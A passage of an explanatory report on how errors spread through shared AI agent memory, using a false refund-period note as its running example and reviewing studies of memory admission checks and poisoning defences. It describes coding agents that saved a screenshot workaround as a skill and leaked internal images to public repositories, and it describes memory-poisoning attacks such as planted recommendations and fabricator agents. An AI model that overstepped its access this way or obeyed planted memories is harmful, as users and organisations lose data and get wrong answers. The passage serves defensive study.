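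This still seems the most promising approach for a support platform, because the platform writes the common instructions itself and knows where each company's text begins. It would not need to guess which text is private, as SafeKV does, or wait for a second user to reuse it. But it would have to keep every company's name and policy out of the shared part, because others could still guess anything there.

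## How agents repeat and reinforce a stored error

A cached answer stays the same each time the cache returns it, but a note in a vector store can lead to more notes. An agent that reads the note produces new text and takes new actions, and the system may save those too. On the support platform, the note "refunds close after 14 days" can lead to more notes through copying, replay and restatement.

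Copying means that an agent retrieves the error and acts on it:

note → a furniture shopper asks for a refund after 20 days → the search returns the note → the agent refuses

Replay means that the system saves the refusal as a solved case, and later agents imitate the case:

refusal → saved case → another shopper asks something similar → the search returns the case → the agent refuses again → another saved case

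Restatement means that an agent stores the claim again in its own words, which is also called write-back:

note → the agent tells a shopper "we accept returns for two weeks" → the agent saves this as a new note → the next search returns both notes → the claim seems to have two sources

Copying leaves one false item in the store. Replay adds cases that a search for the rule could miss, because they may never mention 14 days. Restatement adds notes that seem to support each other, and their text doesn't show that they all came from one shoe retailer.

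### Agents follow their own examples

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, seem to have made the first careful measurement of copying and replay. They studied three agents, mostly using GPT-4o mini. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path for the next few seconds, and one identified attacks from network traffic. For each new task, the agent retrieved one to four similar past tasks and their solutions as examples.

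All agents began with 100 or 180 examples. The researchers then compared four rules for saving new ones, and measured the percentage of tasks that each agent got right:

| What the agent saved | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every task | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Tasks that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Tasks with a correct result | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

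Saving every task made the hospital and driving agents perform worse than saving nothing. Even an unreliable check could help, though. The hospital agent was more than twice as accurate when it saved only the tasks that the model itself considered finished as when it saved everything. The driving agent, however, did worse when it saved the tasks a language model approved than when it saved no new examples.

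Xiong and colleagues call the underlying pattern "experience-following". The more a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more the agent's new solution resembled the old one. This helps when the old solution was right and the new task needs the same answer. It works badly for refund questions, which are nearly the same at all 40 companies but have different right answers.

To measure the harm done by the agent's own errors, the researchers repeated the driving tests with the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's saved paths with correct ones. The agent immediately did better with the correct paths. When it saved everything, or whatever a language model approved, the gap between the two versions grew during the run. Copying alone could explain a constant gap, but the growth suggests that errors were accumulating through replay, although part of it may have come from the agent's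 own records making up a growing share of its memory. When the agent saved only good paths, the gap shrank, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent using its own paths slightly outperformed the version with correct ones.

In another test, the researchers added random errors to the driving agent's starting examples. The agent's performance fell quickly within 500 tasks, even when it saved nothing new. Replay can't explain the fall when the memory didn't change, so the result is evidence of copying.

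They also tried deleting any example that the agent had used at least five times with poor results on average. This raised accuracy on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7% when the system judged results against correct answers. When a language model judged them, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, probably because the judge's mistakes caused useful examples to be deleted. A support platform would be closer to the language-model case, since it has no list of correct answers to show which refusals were wrong.

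### A workaround that became a skill

*PixelLeak*, a report that the security company Glow published on 29 September 2026, revealed that coding agents at a software vendor had stored a bad method and kept using it.

Developers often ask a coding agent to fix part of an interface and to attach screenshots for the reviewer. GitHub, the website where many companies keep their code, let people attach images in a browser, but agents work through a command-line tool that had no such option. Some agents therefore put the screenshots in a new public repository (a folder of files that anyone can open) and linked to them from the company's private repository. Glow found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations in such public repositories, including images of customers' billing records.

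Agents at the software vendor began publishing screenshots in early July, according to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) reports that within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a skill, a set of written instructions that an agent can load for a certain kind of task. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, some showing features weeks or months before release. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* adds that many of the agents came to use the skill for every development ticket.

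The method did what the developers had asked, because reviewers got their screenshots. An agent that saves whatever worked would have kept the method, just as the support agent would keep a refusal that the shopper accepted.

This happened within organisations, not between tenants. The agents passed on an unsafe procedure rather than a false fact, and the harm was that information leaked to the public. If a service pooled skills from many customers, the same procedure could presumably reach other companies' agents.

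GitHub added an attachment option to its command-line tool on 1 September, so agents no longer need the workaround, but those that still have the skill may keep using it. The total number of images is hard to check because Glow, which sells security software, did not publish how it found or counted them. Glow also did not establish whether outsiders had downloaded any.

### How a deleted rule can return

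Agents often store two kinds of memory from their work: records of what they did, and rules that they inferred from those records. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, argue that an error can pass back and forth between the two, which they call error reproduction:

rule → actions that follow the rule → saved records → new rule inferred from those records

Suppose the support platform's operator finds the false note "refunds close after 14 days" and deletes it. The memory store still contains a dozen cases in which the agent refused refunds to shoppers who asked 15 to 20 days after purchase. When the agent next condenses recent cases into lessons, it may write "decline refund requests made more than two weeks after purchase", which restores the error in different wording and with no visible link to the deleted note.

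Wang and colleagues write the chance that this happens in one round of summarising as

P = q × α × η

Here q is the chance that the agent summarises at least one record from a task in which it had read a bad rule. α is the chance that such a summary produces another bad rule, and η is the chance that the store accepts that rule. With invented values of q = 0.5, α = 0.4 and η = 0.5, their product P is 0.1, so one summary in ten would put a bad rule back. An operator can stop this by excluding the affected records, which makes q zero, or by rejecting every bad rule, which makes η zero. The formula follows from the definition of conditional probability. It doesn't show how large these chances are in practice or whether errors grow over time.

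The proposed solution, Anti-Persistence, keeps records of tasks and results but no rules. For each new task, the system retrieves a few similar records. It either gives them to the agent as they are or has a model use them to write temporary guidance, which may be actions to imitate, a general strategy or mistakes to avoid. The system usually chooses the option that has worked best on similar tasks, after applying a small penalty to those that need an extra model call, but it sometimes tries the others. It discards any guidance after the task.

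The researchers tested this on household chores in a text simulation (ALFWorld), purchases in a simulated online shop (WebShop) and simple science experiments (ScienceWorld). Agents went through ten rounds of learning with each of three models. After each round, the researchers froze the memory and tested the agents on separate tasks. The table gives the success rates after the tenth round, in %. Reflexion is an older method in which agents write reflections on their own attempts:

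| Model and test | Records only | Rules only | Records and rules | Reflexion | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ALFWorld | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 46.7 | 54.7 |
| Llama, WebShop | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 45.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama, ScienceWorld | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 22.8 | 30.6 |
| Qwen, ALFWorld | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 87.3 | 96.0 |
| Qwen, WebShop | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 47.3 | 54.0 |
| Qwen, ScienceWorld | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 33.9 | 52.6 |
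| Gemma, ALFWorld | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 98.0 | 97.3 |
| Gemma, WebShop | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| Gemma, ScienceWorld | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 44.5 | 54.1 |

Anti-Persistence averaged 59.9%, compared with 53.5% for records only, and had the highest score in seven of the nine settings. With Gemma, it scored slightly below Reflexion on ALFWorld and slightly below the combination of records and rules on ScienceWorld. Those two differences and its one-point lead with Llama on WebShop were all smaller than the usual variation between runs. Adding stored rules to the records lowered success in seven of the nine settings.

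A more direct test compared Anti-Persistence with a version that saved its guidance for later tasks. Saving the guidance reduced success in all four settings. On ALFWorld, the success rate fell from 54.7% to 26.7% with Llama and from 96.0% to 92.7% with Qwen. This is good evidence that stored rules can do harm, but agents copying the same bad rules could be enough to explain the drop, even if no new rule inherited the errors.

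The evidence for the full loop is weaker. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as harmful if agents succeeded at least five percentage points less often on test tasks in which they retrieved it. They then traced which stored rules had influenced the records behind each new rule. In most of the six settings they examined, new rules were more likely to be flagged if at least one of these earlier rules had been flagged, by as much as 55 percentage points. However, difficult tasks could produce the same pattern, because agents fail at them more often whatever rule they read, and a system tends to retrieve rules from difficult tasks for other difficult tasks. The researchers didn't control for difficulty or report how many rules were in each group, and they describe the result only as an association. The loop is plausible because each step is something agents ordinarily do, but the study doesn't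 establish how often a deleted error returns.

Anti-Persistence would only partly protect the support platform. It would not save "refunds close after 14 days" as a rule, but it would keep the records of the wrong refusals, and an agent could infer the rule from them again.

### Changing one memory at a time

Researchers can measure the effect of a stored belief more directly by changing only that belief. Wang and colleagues did this with 30 tasks in AppWorld, the simulation of everyday apps that So and colleagues used to study stored logins. Agents succeeded at 23% of the tasks without any skills, 40% with correct skills and 20% with incorrect ones. Incorrect skills lowered the success rate by only three points, or about one task in 30, so this small test is better evidence that correct skills help than that incorrect ones hurt.

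Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, edited memories that agents had written. They put coding agents on a simulated island for thirty hours and gave them no task. The program reset each agent's session every hour, but the agent kept its notes. One agent had recorded as fact that it could not place a rock on the ground or on other objects. Hours later, it tried placing the rock higher up and succeeded. It then discovered that throwing the rock produced extra building blocks.

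After the thirty hours, the researchers gave the agents measurable goals, such as building as tall a tower as possible, and deleted selected notes. Agents did worse at a task when they lost the notes on a technique it required. Deleting a false belief improved performance, even though the agent received no new information.

A note that something is impossible can last a long time because an agent that accepts it has no reason to try. Cloos and colleagues also found that agents rarely deleted what they had written. Similarly, an agent on the support platform may not look up the furniture company's policy if its prompt already contains a refund period. But each agent in the island experiment was alone with its own notes, so the experiment measured how a false belief affected the agent that held it, not how the belief spread to others.

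### When one claim seems to have several sources

Restatement makes an error more convincing only if agents give more weight to a claim they find several times. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, studied this in groups of six agents. One agent, the fabricator, had instructions to promote a false claim, and the other five had to judge it for themselves. The 540 claims concerned things that don't exist, such as an invented seventh member of a real pop group.

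In each of ten rounds, the agents searched a small simulated web, read messages from other agents and decided whether to accept the claim. Agents that accepted it published a supporting article, which the others could find in the next round. The simulated web worked as a shared store, and publishing an article was a form of write-back.

When the researchers asked the ten models about the claims without any of this material, no model accepted more than 9.1% of them. After ten rounds, average acceptance ranged from 35.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 94.5% for Qwen3-32B, with GPT-5.5 at 50.4%. Most of the influence came through the shared web. For Qwen3-8B, acceptance was 85.0% when agents could only search the web, 27.5% when they could only exchange messages and 6.6% when they had only their private memories.

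Restatement by the five other agents added very little, with acceptance at 84.4% when they published what they accepted and 83.1% when they never published. A separate test helps explain this by showing that one fabricated search result was usually enough to make a claim convincing. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B ten search results and varied how many were fabricated. It accepted 88.1% of claims when one result was fabricated and at least 98.0% when five or more were.

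The fabricator also kept publishing in both versions of the experiment, so there were many copies even when the other agents wrote none. Nobody keeps publishing the refund note, so any further copies would have to come from the agents themselves, and restatement could matter more.

Once the claims had spread, agents kept accepting them without further promotion. When the fabricator stopped at round 5, acceptance in round 10 was within 0.8 percentage points of its earlier level for both models tested. Publishing articles that refuted the claim reduced Qwen3-8B's acceptance from 84.4% to 57.1%, and sending a correction to every agent reduced it to 27.8%. A general reminder to think independently, given from the start, reduced it only to 79.7%.

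Accepting the claim also affected the agents' later advice. In a follow-up test, the researchers asked agents to recommend three items from the category the claim was about. The agents included the nonexistent item in 13.1–75.8% of their answers, depending on the model and on whether they could search again.

These acceptance rates are probably too high for the refund example. The background pages did not mention the invented things and so could not directly contradict the claims, while the support agent could find the furniture company's actual policy. Acceptance also seems to depend on which model writes the false articles. Claude Opus 5 accepted 47.2% of the claims when Opus 5 also wrote the articles, but only 10.0% of a sample of 100 claims when the much smaller Qwen3-8B wrote them.

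### When the majority corrects an error

Groups of agents can also prevent an error from spreading. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave a false passage to one, two or all of three agents and had the group debate a question. None of the agents had instructions to deceive. The researchers compared the debate with a majority vote among three copies of the same model that answered without discussion. The number of copies that had read the passage was the same as in the debate.

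When only one of the three agents had read the misinformation, the other two could outvote that agent. Debate was never significantly better than a simple vote, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 percentage points worse, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded the others. In groups of five, only 10–36% of the misinformed agents that started with a wrong answer finished with the right one, so the informed agents usually won by outvoting them rather than persuading them.

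Other agents were also more likely to adopt the misinformed agent's answer when it spoke last (24–62% of cases) than when it spoke first (at most 17%). Its arguments were otherwise no more persuasive than those of any other agent that disagreed.

Debate was more useful when most of the group had read the passage, beating voting by up to 24 points, though not with every model and type of question. When all three agents had read the passage, the group still scored 16 to 45 points lower than a single agent that had not read it.

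A shared store can easily give every agent the same error. If the support platform asks two more agents to check a refund answer and both retrieve the same false note, the majority will probably confirm the error. Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of cases. If all three rely on the same note, they are right or wrong together, and the majority is wrong 20% of the time. Three notes that restate one claim should also count as one source, which is possible only if the system records which claims came from which others (their source lineage).

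Becker and colleagues also added one sentence to the prompt, warning that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read a false passage, the warning recovered up to 18 points under voting. It did no measurable harm when the passage was true. In *Manufactured Confidence*, by contrast, telling agents to distrust their memories only made them avoid the decision. The results may differ because Becker and colleagues asked questions that the models could often answer from their own knowledge. A model is unlikely to know a particular furniture company's refund period, so a warning about the refund note would help only if the agent then looked up the policy.

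## Checking a claim before it enters shared memory

An agent that reads a false note may find several copies of it, so it makes sense to check a claim before it enters the store. Admission, the decision whether a note may enter at all, is separate from cleaning the note before storage, which changes what it says. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish four decisions in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*: share the claim, ask for more evidence, keep the claim private or abstain. Only sharing makes the claim available to the other agents. Abstaining makes sense if, for example, two documents give different refund periods and nothing shows which is current.

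Systems use several kinds of rule to decide:

- Under a majority vote, a claim enters if more sources or agents support it than contradict it.
- A rule that counts independent sources first groups together the sources that seem to copy each other, then requires at least two groups.
- A language model can act as judge, reading the claim, its evidence and the memories already shared.
- A consistency check compares the claim with the text it came from or with existing memories.
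- A source-type rule trusts some kinds of source, such as an official register, more than others, such as an ordinary web page.

### Five agents and one document

Suppose the furniture company's refund period is 30 days, but an old help page still gives 14. Five agents read the page, and each proposes the claim "refunds close after 14 days". A majority vote counts five supporters and no opponents, even though all five agents got the claim from the same page.

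Suppose that 14 and 30 days seem equally likely at first, and that each source is right 80% of the time. One source for 14 days makes the odds 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Five independent sources would make the odds 4⁵ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, a probability of about 99.9%. Five agents repeating one page count as only one source, so the probability stays at 80%. A system that treated them as independent would wrongly put it at about 99.9%.

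*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) defines independence by tracing claims back to their original sources. Claims u and v are independent only if

Roots(u) ∩ Roots(v) = ∅

where Roots(u) is the set of acceptable original sources behind u, and neither set may be empty. All five agents' claims have the help page as their only root, so no two of them are independent, however differently the agents word them.

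A judge that can read the original material may not notice this. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that shared one feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, whether a majority vote or a judge made the final decision. People make similar mistakes, which researchers call correlation neglect, according to *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026).

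### A team with invented facts

Li and colleagues built the Correlated Promotion Benchmark to measure what happens after a system admits a false claim. In its main test, six agents worked together for six rounds. The facts were invented, so the models could not already know them. In each round, agents read the team's shared memory and any sources assigned to them, then proposed claims. An admission rule decided what to do with each claim. After the sixth round, the same model answered a question using only the shared memory.

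In one scenario, an agent read on a web page that a county board had appointed Petra Kyle as its head, while another agent read that it had appointed Maro Dain. Two rounds later, a third agent received an official record confirming Kyle's appointment. The researchers fixed in advance which facts were true and which sources copied others, and the admission rules had no access to this information.

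The researchers ran 100 such configurations with each of four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5. Claude also judged whether each proposed claim was false. A person labeled 120 samples without seeing Claude's labels, and the two sets of labels matched in 87% of them.

When the memory held one false claim and no true one, the answering model asserted the false claim in 97–99% of cases, depending on the model. The instructions made this likely by describing the memory as vetted and telling the model to use nothing else. A support agent that can look up a company's policy may do better, but the result shows that an agent with no other source is very unlikely to reject a false memory.

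A competing true claim helped considerably. When memory held one false and one true claim, the model gave only the false answer in 15% of 160 cases and both answers in another 29%. Qwen repeated the false claim, alone or alongside the true one, in 60% of cases and Claude in 16%. The protection weakened as false claims accumulated. With at least three false claims and one true claim, the model gave only the false answer in 42% of cases, though there were only 24 such cases. All these cases came from scenarios like the one about the county board, in which an official record later supported the truth. A true claim without such support might offer less protection.

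### How the rules compared

A good rule admits few false claims and many true ones. The table gives the percentage of false claims that each rule admitted, followed by the percentage of true claims:

| Rule | Qwen | Gemma | Llama | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Majority vote | 100 / 96 | 65 / 46 | 11 / 10 | 67 / 53 |
| Model as judge | 100 / 100 | 99 / 98 | 33 / 32 | 47 / 44 |
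| Independent sources | 31 / 13 | 26 / 12 | 12 / 5 | 25 / 11 |
| Source type | 16 / 48 | 15 / 46 | 14 / 13 | 12 / 35 |

Only the source-type rule admitted a clearly larger share of true claims than of false ones, and it did not do so with Llama. Llama's agents proposed the same claims many times, often without citing a source, so a rule could reject most proposals of a claim and still admit it once. Majority vote rejected 89% of Llama's false claims, yet the answering agent had a false claim available nearly as often as when the system shared everything.

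Counting independent sources did worse than the table may suggest. It admitted no claims in the 60 basic configurations, although some of them gave two agents separate evidence for the same fact. The final answers were correct in at most 17% of the scenarios that contained a true answer.

With the source-type rule, the model gave a false answer in 6–9% of configurations and a correct one in 58–65% of those with a true answer to find. Li and colleagues report false answers in 22–47% of configurations under the other rules that still let the model answer. This range excludes Claude Opus 5 as judge, which reduced false answers to 19% with Claude agents and 20% with Qwen agents. Because Claude was cautious, however, only 40% and 56% of answers, respectively, were correct. The Qwen judge approved every claim.

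The benchmark also has a version without a running team, which uses mostly real claims from public collections. In each of its 400 test cases, the correct decision is to share a claim only if at least two independent sources support it. Claude shared 7.7% of the claims it should have held back, compared with 23–29% for the three smaller models. But it kept 54% of all claims private and made the correct decision only 41% of the time. Two simple classifiers trained on other cases from the benchmark were correct about 65% of the time, while the best hand-written rule was correct 37% of the time. Training helped the classifiers reproduce the benchmark's decisions, which is easier than recognising true claims in a new setting.

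### A copy with an official label

To find out what each rule relied on, the researchers gave one agent a false claim together with a copy of it. The copy was either exact or reworded, and some reworded copies carried the label of an official register document. The table shows how often the model then gave the false answer, in %:

| Rule | Exact copy | Reworded copy | Reworded copy labelled official |
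|---|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 95 | 85 | 85 |
| Majority vote | 88 | 85 | 78 |
| Model as judge | 63 | 67 | 73 |
| Independent sources | 0 | 68 | 75 |
| Source type | 0 | 0 | 70 |

The independent-source rule identified copies by their wording, so reworded copies usually passed. The source-type rule rejected both exact and reworded copies from the web, but accepted reworded copies that had an official label.

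Those labelled copies were the only false claims that the source-type rule admitted in the main test. They appeared in 10 of each model's 100 configurations, which largely explains the 6–9% of false answers. That rate could be much higher in a store where more false claims come from official-looking sources. An operator could make the labels harder to forge by having the program that fetches a document assign them, instead of the agent or the document itself.

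Even a genuine label wouldn't stop the refund note, because the shoe retailer's policy really is an official document.

### Why perfect copy detection is not enough

Li and colleagues also tested an independent-source rule with perfect information about which sources had copied others. No real system would have this information. The rule rejected every exact and reworded copy, including copies of true claims. When the agent had two independent sources for a claim, the rule admitted false claims in 95% of configurations and true claims in 90%.

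Two independent sources can both be wrong. For example, two reviewers might each have returned a sofa last year and correctly reported a 14-day limit. If the furniture company has since extended the limit to 30 days, both reports are out of date, even though neither reviewer copied the other. Counting sources properly keeps a system from overestimating its evidence, but the system still has to check that the evidence is current and applies to the customer it is serving.

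### When agents could not read the store

The benchmark also tested whether agents produce more false claims when they can read what others have stored. The researchers admitted every claim and ran the 60 basic configurations with and without the agents' access to shared memory. The answering agent could read the memory in both versions.

| | Claude, reading on | Claude, reading off | Qwen, reading on | Qwen, reading off |
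|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed claims per configuration | 8.3 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| False claims stored | 28 | 27 | 33 | 33 |
| False answers | 27% | 23% | 30% | 25% |

When Claude's agents could not read the store, they proposed about three quarters fewer claims, but the number of false claims in the store fell by only one. Nearly all the false claims had come from the agents' original sources. Reading the store mostly led the agents to say more about what was already there. This fits the experiment by Yu and colleagues described earlier, in which a false claim was barely more accepted after other agents restated it.

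However, the test could not show whether repetition helps a false claim get past an admission rule. When a system shares everything, a claim enters shared memory the first time an agent proposes it, so further support makes no difference. Under a majority vote, repetition might supply the missing votes, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

The test also lasted only six rounds and included no corrections. The benchmark allows agents' memories to be challenged, downgraded or replaced, but none of the tested rules did so, and all 1,695 false claims admitted across the experiments stayed in memory. The results therefore don't rule out the loop described by Wang and colleagues, in which a deleted rule returns because of records it left behind.

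### Checking a claim against its source

Some errors arise when an agent misreads a document or invents a detail. Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, describe a check for this kind of error. A model reads the proposed memory m and its source text c, and rates how well the text supports the memory, from 0 to 1. It does this K times, and the system admits the memory if

(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K ≥ τ

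where s₁ to s_K are the ratings and τ is the threshold. Zhang and Li recommend five ratings and a threshold of 0.7. Ratings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8 average 0.82, so that memory would enter.

The researchers tested the check on sets in which half the proposed facts were false. With short artificial texts, the false share of admitted facts fell from 50% to 1.2%. With real conversations that contained planted errors, it fell only to 34% on one collection and 37% on another. On one of these collections, the check also rejected 42% of the true facts, mainly because their evidence was implicit or scattered across many messages. These results may overstate how well the check works, because the researchers had already put the correct facts into memory, where the check could find them.

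Checking whether a claim is supported is still better than judging it by how useful it seems, because, as Zhang and Li point out, a false fact can be as relevant and new as the true one. Torres and colleagues tested A-MAC, an admission system that judges memories by how useful they seem, against their email attacks, which still succeeded 84% of the time on average.

ConsistencyGate would catch an agent that read "14 days" and wrote "40 days". It would probably admit "refunds close after 14 days", since the retailer's policy supports it. To catch the missing condition, the model would also have to check whether the source supports the claim for every company that could read it.

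### Comparing memories with one another

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks for planted memories when an agent retrieves them, after they have entered the store. The agent works out separately what each retrieved memory would lead it to do. If one memory leads to a very different line of reasoning from the others, the system discards it. The system also stores the faulty reasoning as a lesson, which the agent consults before acting on later requests.

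Wei and colleagues report that this defence reduced successful attacks by more than 95%, but only some of their results show a reduction that large. When AgentPoison was used against a health-record agent, its success rate at the retrieval stage fell from 100% to about 2% or less. Its success rate for the whole task fell from 100% to between 6% and 36%, depending on the model and search method. For an attack made through ordinary requests, the success rate fell from about 67% to 26% with one model and from 66% to 23% with another. These reductions are useful, but the defence also lowered accuracy on ordinary health-record questions in three of four setups, by as much as 12 percentage points.

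The method assumes that most retrieved memories are sound. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that it fails when an attacker adds enough consistent false entries to form the majority. The same could happen on the support platform without an attacker, if agents had stored a dozen wrong refusals. The system might then discard the correct 30-day policy because it would be the unusual memory.

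Li and colleagues used A-MemGuard's consistency check as an admission rule in their benchmark. The check rejected no false claims with Qwen or Claude, 1% with Gemma and 18% with Llama, because the false claims came with source texts that supported them. With Claude, it also held back about a third of the true claims. The benchmark tested only this part of A-MemGuard, and used ordinary false sources instead of attacks, so these results don't contradict those of Wei and colleagues. They suggest that the check offers little protection against a mistake in a document that an agent has quoted correctly.

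*SMSR* (2026) obtained a better result with a variant that compares the model's answers with and without memory, and uses the one without memory if they differ. Planted entries succeeded in only 3.8% of 450 tests. The questions were about an invented company's policies, which the model could not have learned in training, so the check always flagged the attacker's answer. It would presumably flag a correct policy for the same reason, and so be unsuitable for questions about refunds.

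### Leaving doubtful claims to people

*When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) proposes GovMem, which can share a claim, reject it or send it to a person. GovMem groups reports that share a source, prompt or tool, looks for evidence against the claim, and checks where the claim applies, which is the check the refund note needs.

In simulated tests, 59.7% of the memories admitted by counting repetitions were unsafe to share, compared with 4.0% of those admitted by GovMem, which still admitted 96% of the good memories. On 120 proposed memories from the researchers' own projects, 37.1% of those admitted by a simpler check of sources and scope were unsafe, compared with 3.2% for GovMem. But GovMem admitted only 31 of the 120 and sent 83, or 69%, to human review. At that rate, a platform with 1,000 new proposed memories a day would need people to review about 690 of them.

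A simpler policy did almost as well with less review. It sent every claim without independent support to a person and checked the rest for source and scope. It sent 49% of claims to review, and 3.3% of what it admitted was unsafe. It automatically shared 88% of the good memories, compared with GovMem's 45%. GPT-5.5, used as a judge, sent only 37.5% of claims to review and shared 97% of the good memories, but 9.7% of what it admitted was unsafe.

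Qi and colleagues then examined 133 proposed memories from other coding agents, deliberately choosing doubtful and high-impact cases. Human reviewers found none of them safe to share automatically. They rejected all 11 that had passed an automatic check, often because the check had counted routine output from a testing program as proof. Even people found the memories hard to judge, and the two reviewers initially agreed on only 59% of the decisions. The researchers also prepared 35 tasks to measure how unsafe memories affect later agents, but did not run them.

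Having people review every note on a support platform would be too expensive, but they could review only the notes about to be shared beyond one company.

### Counting sources when an agent reads

An operator can also correct for repetition after the notes are in the store. In CAMA, the system described by Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory Majority*, a trained model estimates which retrieved memories rest on the same evidence for the question at hand. It then calculates an effective number of sources. With the setting used in the experiments, this is

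N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the separate pieces of evidence. Extra copies don't increase a share. For example, if five notes come from the old help page and one comes from the current policy, each source has a share of ½, and N = 1 / (¼ + ¼) = 2. The agent then compares one source with one, instead of five notes with one. CAMA also weighs how reliable each source is. If it has too little independent evidence, it searches again or traces a note back to its origin.

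The researchers added paraphrases and summaries to existing memory tests so that copied claims outnumbered the correct evidence. In one of these tests, CAMA found the right answer in 71.2% of cases, compared with 33.5% for majority voting and 60.7% for the best existing method. It used 14,600 tokens per question, more than four times as many as an ordinary search. Its score fell to 63.4% when it had no recorded links between notes and their sources, so guessing which notes are related works fairly well but does not fully replace a record.

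Such records are still uncommon. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey on tracing agents' evidence, calls the provenance of memories underdeveloped. Asking agents to report their sources isn't enough. In the Correlated Promotion Benchmark, Qwen's agents were told to name any shared memory they relied on, but never did. The store's log showed which memories each agent had retrieved, but not which one it had restated. *MemLineage* (2026) proposes storing each memory with a trust label and links to the memories an agent derived it from.

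These records are also useful after a claim is admitted, because a true claim may later become false. *MemGuard* (2026), which describes a different system from A-MemGuard, found that its improvement came more from keeping the checker's verdict with each memory and using it in later searches and updates than from filtering memories once. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026), agents recorded what each stored conclusion depended on and consulted that record before relying on the conclusion. This was nearly as safe as checking every conclusion again and required 37% fewer checks. If the refund note included a link to the shoe retailer's policy, the agent could check whether the policy was still in force.

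## Why contamination is found late

Some false notes will pass any admission check, and the operator then has to detect them from the answers they produce. That is difficult on the support platform, because a shopper who reads "I'm sorry, refunds close after 14 days" has no reason to suspect a mistake. The reply is clear and polite, and many shops have such a rule. In one of Yang and colleagues' hospital collections, 98% of failures were wrong answers rather than missing answers, which attract attention.

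A false note also does no harm until somebody asks a question that matches it. The refund note might lie unused through a quiet month and first mislead an agent when people start returning Christmas presents. In an invented example from Microsoft, a finance director clicks a "Summarize with AI" button, which plants a recommendation for a cloud supplier in the assistant's memory. Weeks later, when the director has forgotten the click, the assistant strongly recommends that supplier and the company signs a contract worth millions. *Hidden in Memory*, a study of such attacks, describes false memories that lie dormant and then re-emerge in several later conversations.

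Each company sees only its own errors. The furniture company's staff might find one wrong refusal among hundreds of good answers and put it down to chance. Only the platform's operator can see that 40 companies have the same problem, and only if it compares their complaints.

Many logs record the question and the answer but not the stored notes that the agent read in between. An investigator can then confirm that the agent gave the wrong refund period but can't find out why, and may blame the wrong part of the system. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) found that a standard diagnostic tool identified the model as the cause of all 64 failures that actually came from a shared vector store, while safety classifiers flagged nothing. An operator who believes such a diagnosis may retrain or replace the model and leave the false entry in the store.

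### A thousand wrong answers before the first flag

A rough calculation shows how long human review could take. Suppose the shoe retailer has extended its own refund period to 30 days, so that the old note is now wrong for all 40 companies. Each company's shoppers get 5 wrong answers a day, or 200 a day across the platform. Staff review 1% of all answers, chosen at random, and a reviewer who sees one of the wrong answers recognises the error one time in ten. The chance that a particular wrong answer gets flagged is

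p = 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

and the first flag comes on average after 1/p = 1,000 wrong answers. The platform reaches that number in 5 days. By then, reviewers will typically have read about ten of the wrong answers and approved nine of them. A company that relies on its own reviews collects only 5 wrong answers a day, so it would wait 200 days on average.

| | Wrong answers, on average | Whole platform | One company alone |
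|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 1,000 | 5 days | 200 days |
| Staff review 5% of answers | 200 | 1 day | 40 days |
| Reviewers recognise 1 error in 100 | 10,000 | 50 days | 2,000 days |
| Nobody investigates until the third flag | 3,000 | 15 days | 600 days |

The wait for a first flag can be much longer than average. If each wrong answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flagged, the chance that n wrong answers pass without a flag is 0.999ⁿ, which is 37% for 1,000 answers and 5% for 3,000.

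The calculation assumes that wrong answers arrive at a steady rate from the first day, so any time the note lay unused must be added to the result. It also assumes that every reviewer is equally likely to recognise the error, but a reviewer who knows the furniture company's policy would catch it nearly every time, and one who believes that 14 days is normal would never catch it. If a small company's only reviewer believes this, the error could go unnoticed indefinitely.

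The least realistic assumption is probably that somebody acts on the first flag. If all 40 companies review their own answers, one of them will still flag an error after 5 days on average. But that company will probably apologise to one shopper and carry on without telling the other 39. To benefit from the shorter time, the operator has to collect flags from all the companies and look for the note that caused the errors.

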